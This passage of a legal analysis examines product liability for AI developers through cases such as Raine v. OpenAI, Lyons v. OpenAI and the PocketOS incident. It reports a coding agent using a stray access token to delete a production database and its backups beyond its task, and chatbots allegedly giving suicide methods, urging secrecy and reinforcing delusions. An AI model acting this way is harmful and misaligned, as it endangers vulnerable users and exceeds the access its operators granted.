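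Google's spokesman said Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling on component suppliers "historic" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Because the case settled, no court decided what role Google had played.

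The ruling became more important to other families when Character.AI went bankrupt, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A claimant who cannot collect from an app maker has a strong reason to pursue the company that supplied its technology. But a supplier is not liable just because it can pay, so the claimant would still have to satisfy section 5.

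### Parts added later

Sometimes a product becomes dangerous only when its owner adds something from another company. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. The manufacturers often delivered them without asbestos, and the Navy added it. Two Navy veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer. The asbestos companies had gone bankrupt, so the veterans and their wives sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger.

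The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part it did not supply if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, if the product comes with a similar part that will need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it. This rule falls between the manufacturers' position, that they owed no warning about parts they had not supplied, and a lower court's, that they could be liable if they could foresee the use of asbestos.

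The decision binds courts only in maritime cases. Outside maritime law, the Third Restatement generally requires a supplier to warn only about the risks of its own product, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*.

If courts extended the reasoning in *DeVries* to AI, it would matter most for agents. Suppose a developer tells customers to connect its agent to a particular email tool, knowing that strangers can use the tool to slip instructions to the agent. The developer should warn customers about the combination, even though it did not make the tool. If a customer connects an obscure tool that the developer never recommended and the agent does not need, the developer would owe no warning, even if it could have guessed that someone might do so.

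For ordinary apps, *DeVries* tends to favour the developer. An app that cannot work without a model resembles the pump in that case, with the model as the part. The Court thought the maker of the whole product was usually better placed to warn than a parts maker, who may know only that customers could use the part in any number of ways. It left open the possibility that a parts maker must sometimes warn too.

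### General-purpose models as components

A serious objection to treating a model as a component is that its behavior depends on the app around it. A court can examine a furnace separately from the factory because it heats metal wherever it stands. A general-purpose model might play a patient tutor in one app and a murderer in a horror game in another, because each app maker gives it different instructions, documents and tools. A threatening sentence that would be a defect in the tutor could be what the game's players want. It is therefore hard to say whether the model is defective when considered apart from any app.

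Developers can use this objection to argue for less liability. Courts limited the liability of component suppliers partly so that suppliers would not need an expert in every customer's line of business. A developer whose model runs in thousands of apps would need more experts than any maker of presses. Courts have also applied the rule to raw materials, which are among the most general-purpose components. A federal court in Tennessee held that a company supplying a sound raw material for a medical device did not have to anticipate the dangers another manufacturer might create by using it.

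Claimants can argue that a model, unlike a raw material, interacts directly with the user. Its developer trains it to respond to people and often advertises it for the very uses that app makers choose. A developer that hosts the model may also be able to cut off an app that misuses it, whereas a steel supplier cannot stop a buyer from using steel that has already been delivered.

Section 5 is still useful, though the objection makes it harder to apply. A court can test the model under the kinds of instructions its developer expects customers to give. If the model encourages users' suicidal thoughts in a tutoring app, in a recipe app and with no instructions at all, the fault is in the model. If it does so only when an app maker has told it never to break character, those instructions are a more likely cause. Cases between these are harder. For example, if the developer permits an instruction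 that many app makers use and that reliably disables a safeguard, the claimant has a good argument that the model was defective for a use the developer expected.

### Fine-tuning and substantial alteration

A firm that fine-tunes a model changes the component itself, so the original developer may argue that this is a substantial change that would end its liability under section 402A.

A change to a product does not always end the supplier's liability. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, covers suppliers of parts and of materials for further processing. Under it, a substantial change relieves the supplier of liability only if the change was a cause of the harm.

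Suppose a developer's model gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. A law firm fine-tunes the model on contracts, and an employee is hurt following that same advice. The fine-tuning had nothing to do with the injury, so the developer should remain liable for any defect that was there from the start. If a company instead fine-tunes the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and someone gets hurt as a result, that company is the natural defendant because its change caused the harm.

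What should happen is less clear if harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakens a safeguard. The developer can say that the model was safe when supplied. But if the developer offered the model for fine-tuning knowing that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect, the claimant can argue that the safeguard was inadequate for the intended use. The New Mexico instruction gives that argument some support, because it also covers a component in a condition in which the supplier could reasonably have expected it to be used.

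The firm that fine-tunes the model will usually have a harder time denying responsibility. Courts generally spare dealers in used goods from strict liability, but *Bolger* notes that dealers can lose that protection if they rebuild or recondition the goods, because that makes them more like manufacturers. Fine-tuning a model and offering it to the public is a similar step.

### The developer's own app compared with someone else's

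A developer that offers its own app is responsible for the model, the software around it and how they work together. If the model is used in someone else's app, the developer is responsible for defects in the model, and for the rest only if it took a substantial part in the integration.

In *Garcia*, the plaintiff objected to the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the inability to exclude indecent content. A company that had only supplied the model would have a good defence to these objections, because they all concern decisions about the app. Its defence would be weaker against the complaint that Characters claimed to be human, if the model tended to do that without instructions from the app maker.

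Suppose a user suffers $9 million in damages, and a jury attributes one third of the harm to a defect in the model and two thirds to defects in the app. A developer that made both pays $9 million. If another firm made the app and can pay its share, the developer ultimately pays $3 million. If that firm is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the full $9 million under joint and several liability, or $3 million in a state that limits each defendant to its own share. If the model had no defect and the developer did not help integrate it into the app, the developer pays nothing.

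Selling an AI model directly instead of through an app maker is a bigger change than selling a car directly instead of through a dealer. A dealer mostly passes on what the manufacturer made, while an app maker makes part of the product. A developer that launches its own app therefore takes on new liability because it makes the rest of the product, not because it deals with the user. If it built a complete chatbot for a bank to offer its customers, it would be responsible for the same design without selling anything to a consumer.

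## Proving defect and cause against a developer

A developer that is the only seller of its app is the obvious firm to sue, but the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit in San Francisco over the death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, illustrates what a claimant must prove. No court has yet decided whether its allegations are true.

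### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, makes strict liability and negligence claims about both ChatGPT's design and its warnings.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety. From January 2025, it allegedly gave him detailed information about suicide methods. It also allegedly urged him to hide his intentions from his family, offered to draft a suicide note, and gave him technical advice a few hours before he died on April 11, 2025. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

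The family blames several design choices:

- In May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse requests about self-harm. The new guidelines told it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation".
- In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.
- ChatGPT remembered personal details, flattered users and imitated human empathy, which encouraged Adam to depend on it.
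- OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, as it did when users asked for copyrighted text.

The complaint is inconsistent about when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule, giving May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. It also says that the guidelines still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, while telling it to assume that users meant well. The family can argue that these instructions conflicted. OpenAI can answer that it never permitted ChatGPT to help anyone harm themselves.

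In its warning claims, the family alleges that OpenAI did not tell users or parents about the risk of dependence, the limits of its safeguards or the special danger to vulnerable minors. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family says OpenAI knew this earlier and should have told people.

### OpenAI's answer

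OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had described asking people for help and being ignored. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

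Either side could use the figure of 100 referrals. It suggests that the safeguards often worked and that Adam did not act on the referrals, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger and kept talking to him anyway.

In its filing, OpenAI also blames the death, "in whole or in part", on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the company relies on its terms, which forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it to discuss suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

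In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that hard to show, because its guidelines covered conversations about suicide and its terms prohibited them, which suggests that it foresaw them. Evidence that Adam deliberately got around a safeguard would help OpenAI more, though mainly as a reason to reduce the damages.

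A developer can also defend itself by pointing to its testing. The complaint says that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when OpenAI apparently tested it with single questions. Its score fell to 73.5 percent in later tests with longer conversations. The family also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's competing event. Testing is good evidence of reasonable care, so it bears mainly on the negligence claims.

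### What an ordinary user would expect

The family says GPT-4o fails both of California's tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury decides whether ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way.

The use was probably foreseeable, since the complaint quotes Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". On safety, the family says nobody would expect a chatbot to befriend a distressed child and then give him instructions for suicide. If the chats show that ChatGPT did this, many jurors would agree. OpenAI would reply that ordinary users know a chatbot can be wrong, and that ChatGPT kept telling Adam to seek help.

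OpenAI might also argue that the jury should not use this test. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), which concerned how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Jurors need no engineering knowledge to judge a chatbot that encourages a teenager to die, but few would know how reliably software can recognise a crisis that develops over thousands of messages. The test therefore suits the complaint about what ChatGPT said better than the complaint about what it failed to detect.

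### Whether a safer design was worth its cost

California's risk-benefit test would require OpenAI to justify its design only after the family had shown that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Because OpenAI mainly disputes causation, the test helps the family less than it seems to.

If the family gets past that step, the jury would consider how serious and how likely the danger was. The harm is extremely serious, but its likelihood is disputed. The complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then die by suicide. Altman multiplied the number of suicides by the rough share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so his estimate would be the same even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

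Next, the jury would consider whether a safer design was feasible. The family proposes that ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide methods, end dangerous conversations, alert parents and check users' ages. OpenAI had used refusals before, and the family says the company already ended conversations about copyrighted text. OpenAI has also added protections since the suit; its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says parents can now receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. In strict liability cases, California courts let claimants use such later improvements as evidence of a defect, but federal courts generally do not.

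National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a possible difficulty with asking for a safer design. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. If nobody can trace an answer to a particular part of the model, an expert may struggle to say what the developer should have changed. But this is not much of an obstacle in *Raine*, because a developer can add an age check or parental alerts without knowing how the model picks its words.

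Finally, the jury would consider the drawbacks. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot in a week and 10,000 of them are at serious risk. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 9,000 people correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. If the chatbot only shows the people it flags a crisis line number, such as 988 in the United States, the mistakes do little harm. If it ends the conversation, it may cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. If it alerts a teenager's parent and that parent is abusive, it may put the teenager in danger.

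Refusing to give instructions for suicide has far fewer drawbacks than refusing to discuss suicide at all, because the user can still talk to the chatbot about despair. The family's case is strongest on this point, and OpenAI would have trouble naming a benefit of the instructions that Adam allegedly received.

### Warnings and the heeding presumption

In a warning case, the claimant has to show that an adequate warning would have made a difference, which is hard to prove when the user has died. Many states therefore apply a heeding presumption, under which the court assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. The idea comes from the official commentary to section 402A, which lets a seller that gives a warning assume that people will follow it. Courts extended this assumption to claimants who never got a warning.

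California courts have not generally adopted the presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer Inc.* (2001), a widow said the antidepressant Zoloft had led her husband to kill himself. A federal judge applying California law declined to presume that a better warning would have mattered. The widow lost because her husband's doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did provide.

Even in a state with the presumption, OpenAI could try to rebut it with the 100 referrals. If Adam did not follow advice to seek help, a general notice when he signed up might not have changed much. The family has a good reply, that the missing warnings were also for his parents. The complaint says his parents would have prevented or monitored his use if they had known the risks. They can testify to that, although a jury may discount what grieving parents say they would have done.

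### Faults that nobody can trace

Sometimes a product plainly goes wrong but nobody can say what was wrong with it. Most states then let the claimant rely on the malfunction doctrine, which section 3 of the Third Restatement sets out. A jury may infer a defect, without identifying it, if two things are true:

- The accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect.
- The cause was not solely something else, such as the user's mistakes or damage after the sale.

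If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, for example, the owner doesn't need to find the faulty part.

The doctrine could help with AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to rename some photographs, and it deletes the user's business accounts. Perhaps nobody will ever work out why, but an agent that works properly does not usually do that. Direct sale makes the second condition easier to meet, since no app maker's instructions could have caused the deletion. If the agent had come from another firm, the developer could blame that firm's software.

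The doctrine would be much less useful in *Raine*. People die by suicide for many reasons, and a death does not by itself suggest that a product was defective. The family also does not need the doctrine, because it has identified the design choices it objects to. Because even well-designed chatbots make mistakes, a user who got one wrong answer could not rely on the doctrine either, unless wrong answers of that kind ordinarily come from a defect.

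### The developer's knowledge and records

Selling directly to consumers helps the claimant most with evidence. OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model, ran the app and decided what to tell users, so it cannot say that it relied on another company to warn Adam, or that another company's instructions made ChatGPT behave as it did.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The family uses these figures to argue that OpenAI knew he was in danger and had the means to step in.

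A flag in a database does not prove that any employee knew about Adam, and flags from 2025 do not show what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o in 2024. But OpenAI supplied the model to Adam every day until he died, and could have changed how it responded to such flags at any time. The complaint also alleges that the system gave the last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of zero. That score weakens the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger at that moment, but supports the claim that OpenAI's detection system was defective.

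The logs can also help people who never used the product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a woman who sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, which she could not have got from her own account.

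Direct sale removes disputes between the developer and an app maker over who is to blame. If Adam had talked to the same model through another firm's tutoring app, his parents might have needed records from both companies, and each could have blamed the other. OpenAI might have seen his messages without knowing his age, while the app maker might have known his age but not how the model worked.

### Suicide and the user's own fault

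Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person liable for another's suicide. They often treated the suicide as a voluntary act that broke the connection between the defendant's carelessness and the death (a "superseding cause").

California makes exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court said that a careless defendant can be liable for a suicide if the defendant caused a mental condition in which the victim could not resist the impulse to die. The Raines could argue that dependence on ChatGPT put Adam in that condition, but OpenAI's evidence that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier would weaken that argument. Their better argument is the general rule that an act does not break the causal connection if the defendant should have guarded against that act. For example, a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient cannot excuse the failure by saying that the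 patient chose to die.

OpenAI would argue that it does not owe chatbot users the duties a hospital owes its patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The same year, in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.*, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

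The Raines can distinguish both cases if they prove their allegations. They allege that ChatGPT actively helped Adam, which is worse than failing to refer him to a professional. Osbourne recorded the same songs for everyone and did not know who was listening, whereas ChatGPT was replying to a boy who had told it what he planned to do.

The family would still have to show that ChatGPT made a difference. According to the complaint, Adam's messages about self-harm increased tenfold after OpenAI changed its guidelines in February 2025. The change might explain the increase, but he might also have written more because he was getting worse for other reasons, or because the conversations and his illness were making each other worse. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to say what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused to help him, but they do not by themselves defeat the claim, since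 the law protects vulnerable people as well as healthy ones.

If both ChatGPT and Adam's own conduct contributed, the jury could divide the responsibility. The California Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978) that a user's fault reduces damages even in a strict liability case. If a jury valued the family's loss at $10 million and assigned 20 percent of the fault to Adam, his parents would recover $8 million. Jurors would have to judge him by what is reasonable to expect of someone his age, and many would be reluctant to blame a suicidal 16-year-old at all.

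Direct sale doesn't change what a jury would have to decide about cause and fault. Even if Adam had used the chatbot through another firm's app, a jury would still have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death and whether he shared the blame.

### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 suits against OpenAI together in February 2026 so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

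MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers for the claimants. Microsoft was also a defendant by then. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October lawyers filed four more suits, which they expected to be added to the proceeding.

As of early December 2026, there was no reported trial date or ruling on whether the coordinated claims are legally sufficient. Coordination lets the claimants share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal records, and one ruling on ChatGPT's design could affect all the cases. Causation will still differ between claimants, because each has a different history and had different conversations with ChatGPT.

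### Lyons v. OpenAI

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) says that he had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him.

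One of the coordinated state cases concerns his mother's death. His estate sued in federal court in December 2025, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. Judge Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one, explaining that ChatGPT could have caused one death without causing the other. The warning claims might also have different outcomes, because OpenAI may have known more about the risk of self-harm than about the risk of violence to others. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

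Adams's estate has the simpler case on fault, because she was not the user and did nothing a jury could call misuse. But it has to connect ChatGPT to her death through her son's decision to kill her. Soelberg's estate has to explain why it should recover for the death of a man who had just committed murder, and its best answer is that his delusions had left him unable to control what he did. Both estates would rely on the same chat logs.

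### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University include *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, brought by the family of one victim. The people who were shot had not been using ChatGPT, and the man who allegedly used it meant to hurt them. As in *Benavides*, the victims did not have to be the defendant's customers, but their families do need to show that OpenAI should be held responsible for another person's crime.

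In response to one of the suits, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first point depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT. If he asked only ordinary factual questions, OpenAI is probably right. If he described his plan, or asked a series of questions that made sense only as preparation for an attack, the crime was much easier to foresee. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable after teenage listeners, racing to win a prize, forced another driver off the road. The station had urged its listeners to hurry, so their recklessness was foreseeable. A claimant who could show that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman would have a similar argument, although murder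 is very different from reckless driving and a Florida court would not have to follow *Weirum*.

A product warning that ChatGPT could be dangerous would not have stopped a man planning a massacre, so the heeding presumption gives the families no real help. A call to the police might have worked, but requiring one would impose a duty to report a customer, which is different from a manufacturer's usual duty to warn. California recognised a similar duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. A Florida appeals court refused to impose such a duty on psychiatrists in 1991, which makes it harder to impose one on a chatbot company without legislation.

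The families may do better with their claims about ChatGPT's design, because OpenAI could have made it refuse to help even if it reported no one. They would then have to show that a refusal would have prevented the attack or made it less deadly. That would be difficult if the gunman could have found the same information in a minute with a search engine, and easier if ChatGPT had combined scattered facts into a plan or talked him out of his doubts.

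If a jury found OpenAI liable, it might not be allowed to assign part of the damages to the gunman. In *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a shop and its landlord shift part of the damages onto a man who had shot a customer in the car park, because the shooting was the danger they should have guarded against. The legislature has since changed that rule for owners of commercial property. If the rule still applies to product claims, OpenAI could owe the full damages, whereas the judgment in *Benavides* made Tesla responsible for only its own share. That difference would come from Florida's rules on intentional crimes, which would also apply to an app maker using OpenAI's model.

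## What terms of service, warranties and safety claims change

A developer that sells directly has a contract with its user, which a manufacturer selling through shops often lacks. Product liability does not depend on that contract, but the contract lets the user sue over a broken promise, even if the only loss is money. The developer writes the contract, so it can limit what it owes and choose where the user may bring a claim.

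### Warranties

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone sells. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has enacted, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. The main implied warranty, merchantability, requires goods sold by a merchant to be fit for their ordinary purpose. This warranty made the grocer in *Ryan* liable for the pin in the bread.

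Many states still require privity for an implied warranty claim, especially when the buyer has lost only money. In those states, the buyer can bring this claim against a manufacturer only if the manufacturer sold the goods directly to the buyer.

Express warranties depend less on privity, because a manufacturer can make promises to people who buy from someone else. In *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932), a man bought a Ford from a dealer after reading in Ford's printed material that the windshield was shatterproof. A pebble broke it, and the glass injured his eye. The Washington Supreme Court let him sue Ford over the statement, although he had no contract with Ford.

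The Code's warranties cover goods, so a court that considers a hosted chatbot a service might not imply a warranty of merchantability. Ordinary contract law would still hold the developer to its own promises. Subscribers are relying on contract law in *Kahn v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action about the Claude Max plans. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic advertised the $100 and $200 plans as giving five and 20 times more usage than its Pro plan. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but the weekly limits rose by less. The plaintiffs calculated that for one model the plans gave only 3.5 and six times Pro's weekly usage.

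Anthropic replied that the subscribers were ignoring the wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. In November 2026 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation proceed, noting that the explanation about sessions was two links away from the main sales pages. He dismissed claims under two California laws on unfair business practices and false advertising. These subscribers could not have recovered anything under product liability, because they lost only money.

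### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, tort law generally does not compensate people for purely financial loss from a defective product, such as lost profits or the cost of replacing it. People can still sue in tort for injuries and for damage to property other than the product itself.

In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced so violently that he could not use it normally. The California Supreme Court let him recover his payments and lost profits from the manufacturer, but only because the manufacturer had given him a written warranty. The court thought a buyer should not have to bear the risk of physical injury, but could fairly bear the risk that a product would not suit his business, unless the manufacturer had promised it would.

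A buyer can get such a promise without a direct sale, as in *Seely*, where the manufacturer had sold the truck through a dealer. But a user who has lost money usually has a weak claim without a promise or a contract.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's main database (Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent was Cursor, another company's product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

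PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

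PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database. Customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, ask whether the AI company, the coding tool or the firm that gave the agent access should be liable. For financial loss, the answer depends heavily on who had a contract with whom. Crane's account suggests the following:

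| Who lost money | Contract with | No apparent contract with |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Cursor and Railway | Anthropic, for the model inside Cursor |
| Car rental businesses | PocketOS | Cursor, Railway, Anthropic |
| People who had booked cars | Their rental business | PocketOS, Cursor, Railway, Anthropic |

PocketOS's best claims are therefore against Cursor and Railway. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy production environments. PocketOS could argue that this was an express warranty, but Cursor could reply that "can stop" is not a promise to stop every such action. Railway let anyone with a valid token delete a volume immediately through its programming interface, although deletions made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. In *Victim of AI agent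 that deleted company's entire database*, Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's explanation as admitting some culpability. Both companies could blame PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could find it.

A tort claim against Anthropic would be harder. PocketOS could argue that the agent damaged its property, since a database is not part of the coding tool, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. Now that Railway has recovered the data, most of the remaining loss is probably lost time and business. The rental businesses would have an even weaker claim. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, and a court could treat lost car bookings the same way.

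If PocketOS had bought a coding agent directly from Anthropic, it would have had a contract with the developer, but that contract might have been worth little. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the user is responsible for the agent's actions and accepts that they may not go as intended. Someone on a $200 monthly plan could recover at most $1,200.

### The developers' consumer terms

That limit comes from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain similar limits, but the three documents differ on where users can bring claims.

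| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap (whichever is greater) | 12 months' fees or $100 | Six months' fees or $100 | 12 months' fees or $200 |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out | San Francisco courts | Santa Clara County courts |
| Class-action waiver | Yes | No | No |
| Who must cover the firm's losses from other people's claims | Businesses | All users | Businesses |
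| Users under 18 | From 13, with a parent's permission | Not allowed | With a parent's permission if too young to manage an account |

For someone who pays $20 a month for a year, the liability caps are $240 at OpenAI and Google and $120 at Anthropic. All three companies offer their services "as is" and disclaim implied warranties, in capital letters because the law calls for such disclaimers to be conspicuous. Anthropic goes furthest by explicitly excluding strict liability claims. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

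Liability caps and disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows. They have the most effect on financial losses, where courts often let the parties decide who bears the risk.

### Disclaimers after an injury

Disclaimers do not defeat a strict liability claim for personal injury. In *Vandermark*, Traynor called the dealer's contractual limits "immaterial" to that liability. The Third Restatement has the same rule for people injured by new products. If a court held that a chatbot was a product and that a defect in it had killed someone, a $100 liability cap in the terms of service would not reduce the damages.

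Negligence is less clear, because courts sometimes enforce agreements not to sue over carelessness, which gyms often use. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), however, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce one that a hospital had required from a patient, who needed treatment and could not bargain over the terms. A recipe chatbot resembles the gym, while one that people use for medical advice is closer to the hospital, although its developer will say that it never offered medical care. A developer that persuades a court to treat its chatbot as a service may therefore avoid strict liability and also have a better chance of enforcing its terms against the remaining negligence claim. Some statutes, however, void such waivers.

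The terms can also serve as warnings. OpenAI tells users to check output and not to use it as a substitute for professional advice. If a user relied on a wrong dose from ChatGPT without checking it, OpenAI could argue that the user was partly at fault. But a court might give little weight to a warning in a document that hardly anyone reads. A warning also does not usually excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

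### Arbitration

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, but it does not reduce what the developer owes. OpenAI's clause covers any claim relating to its terms or services, which is broad enough to include injury claims. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small claims court.

States have limited power to keep injury cases out of arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center, Inc. v. Brown* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not prohibit nursing homes from requiring arbitration of future injury and death claims, because a federal statute protects arbitration agreements. An arbitrator would have to apply the same product liability law as a court. But the hearing would be private, the losing side would have little right to appeal, and the decision would not bind anyone else.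 If many claims went to arbitration, courts would have fewer chances to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

The private injury suits against OpenAI that Bernard and Hendrix describe are in court despite the arbitration clause, but the clause may still be valid. The injured person may have opted out of it or never accepted it, or OpenAI may have chosen not to invoke it. A company can also lose its right to arbitrate if it litigates a case for long enough.

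The class-action waiver matters most for small losses. A Claude Max subscriber who received $60 less usage than expected would not hire a lawyer alone, but thousands of subscribers could share one. Anthropic's terms have no arbitration clause or class waiver, so *Kahn* could go ahead in federal court as a proposed class action. OpenAI subscribers with the same complaint would probably have to bring separate arbitrations unless they had opted out. If 25 or more of them used the same lawyers and filed similar claims within 90 days, the arbitrator would hear the claims in batches of up to 50.

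### Minors and heirs

Minors can cancel most contracts. In California they can do so before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if a minor dies in that period, the heirs or estate can cancel instead. The parents of a 16-year-old like Adam Raine could therefore cancel his agreement with OpenAI, including the arbitration clause. Some courts have held minors to a contract if they kept using the service while rejecting its terms, but that reasoning does not fit a user who has died.

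Under Google's terms, a parent who allows a child to use its services accepts the terms and is responsible for the child's activity. Google could therefore argue that the terms apply to the parent's own claims. States differ on whether a parent can give up the child's right to sue.

When an adult user dies, there are usually two kinds of claim. The estate can bring the claim the user would have had, and is normally bound by what the user agreed to. The family can also sue for its own loss. In Texas, the family must arbitrate its claim if the user would have had to. California courts usually treat the family's claim as separate, so an agreement that only the user made does not bind the family, although there is an exception for medical malpractice.

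Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, was an adult. If he accepted OpenAI's terms and did not opt out, OpenAI could ask an arbitrator to hear his estate's claims. His agreement would not bind his mother's estate.

### Injured strangers

A disclaimer or arbitration clause does not normally bind someone who never agreed to it. A person attacked by a chatbot user has not accepted the developer's terms of service, just as a pedestrian hit by a car has not accepted the driver's contract with the carmaker.

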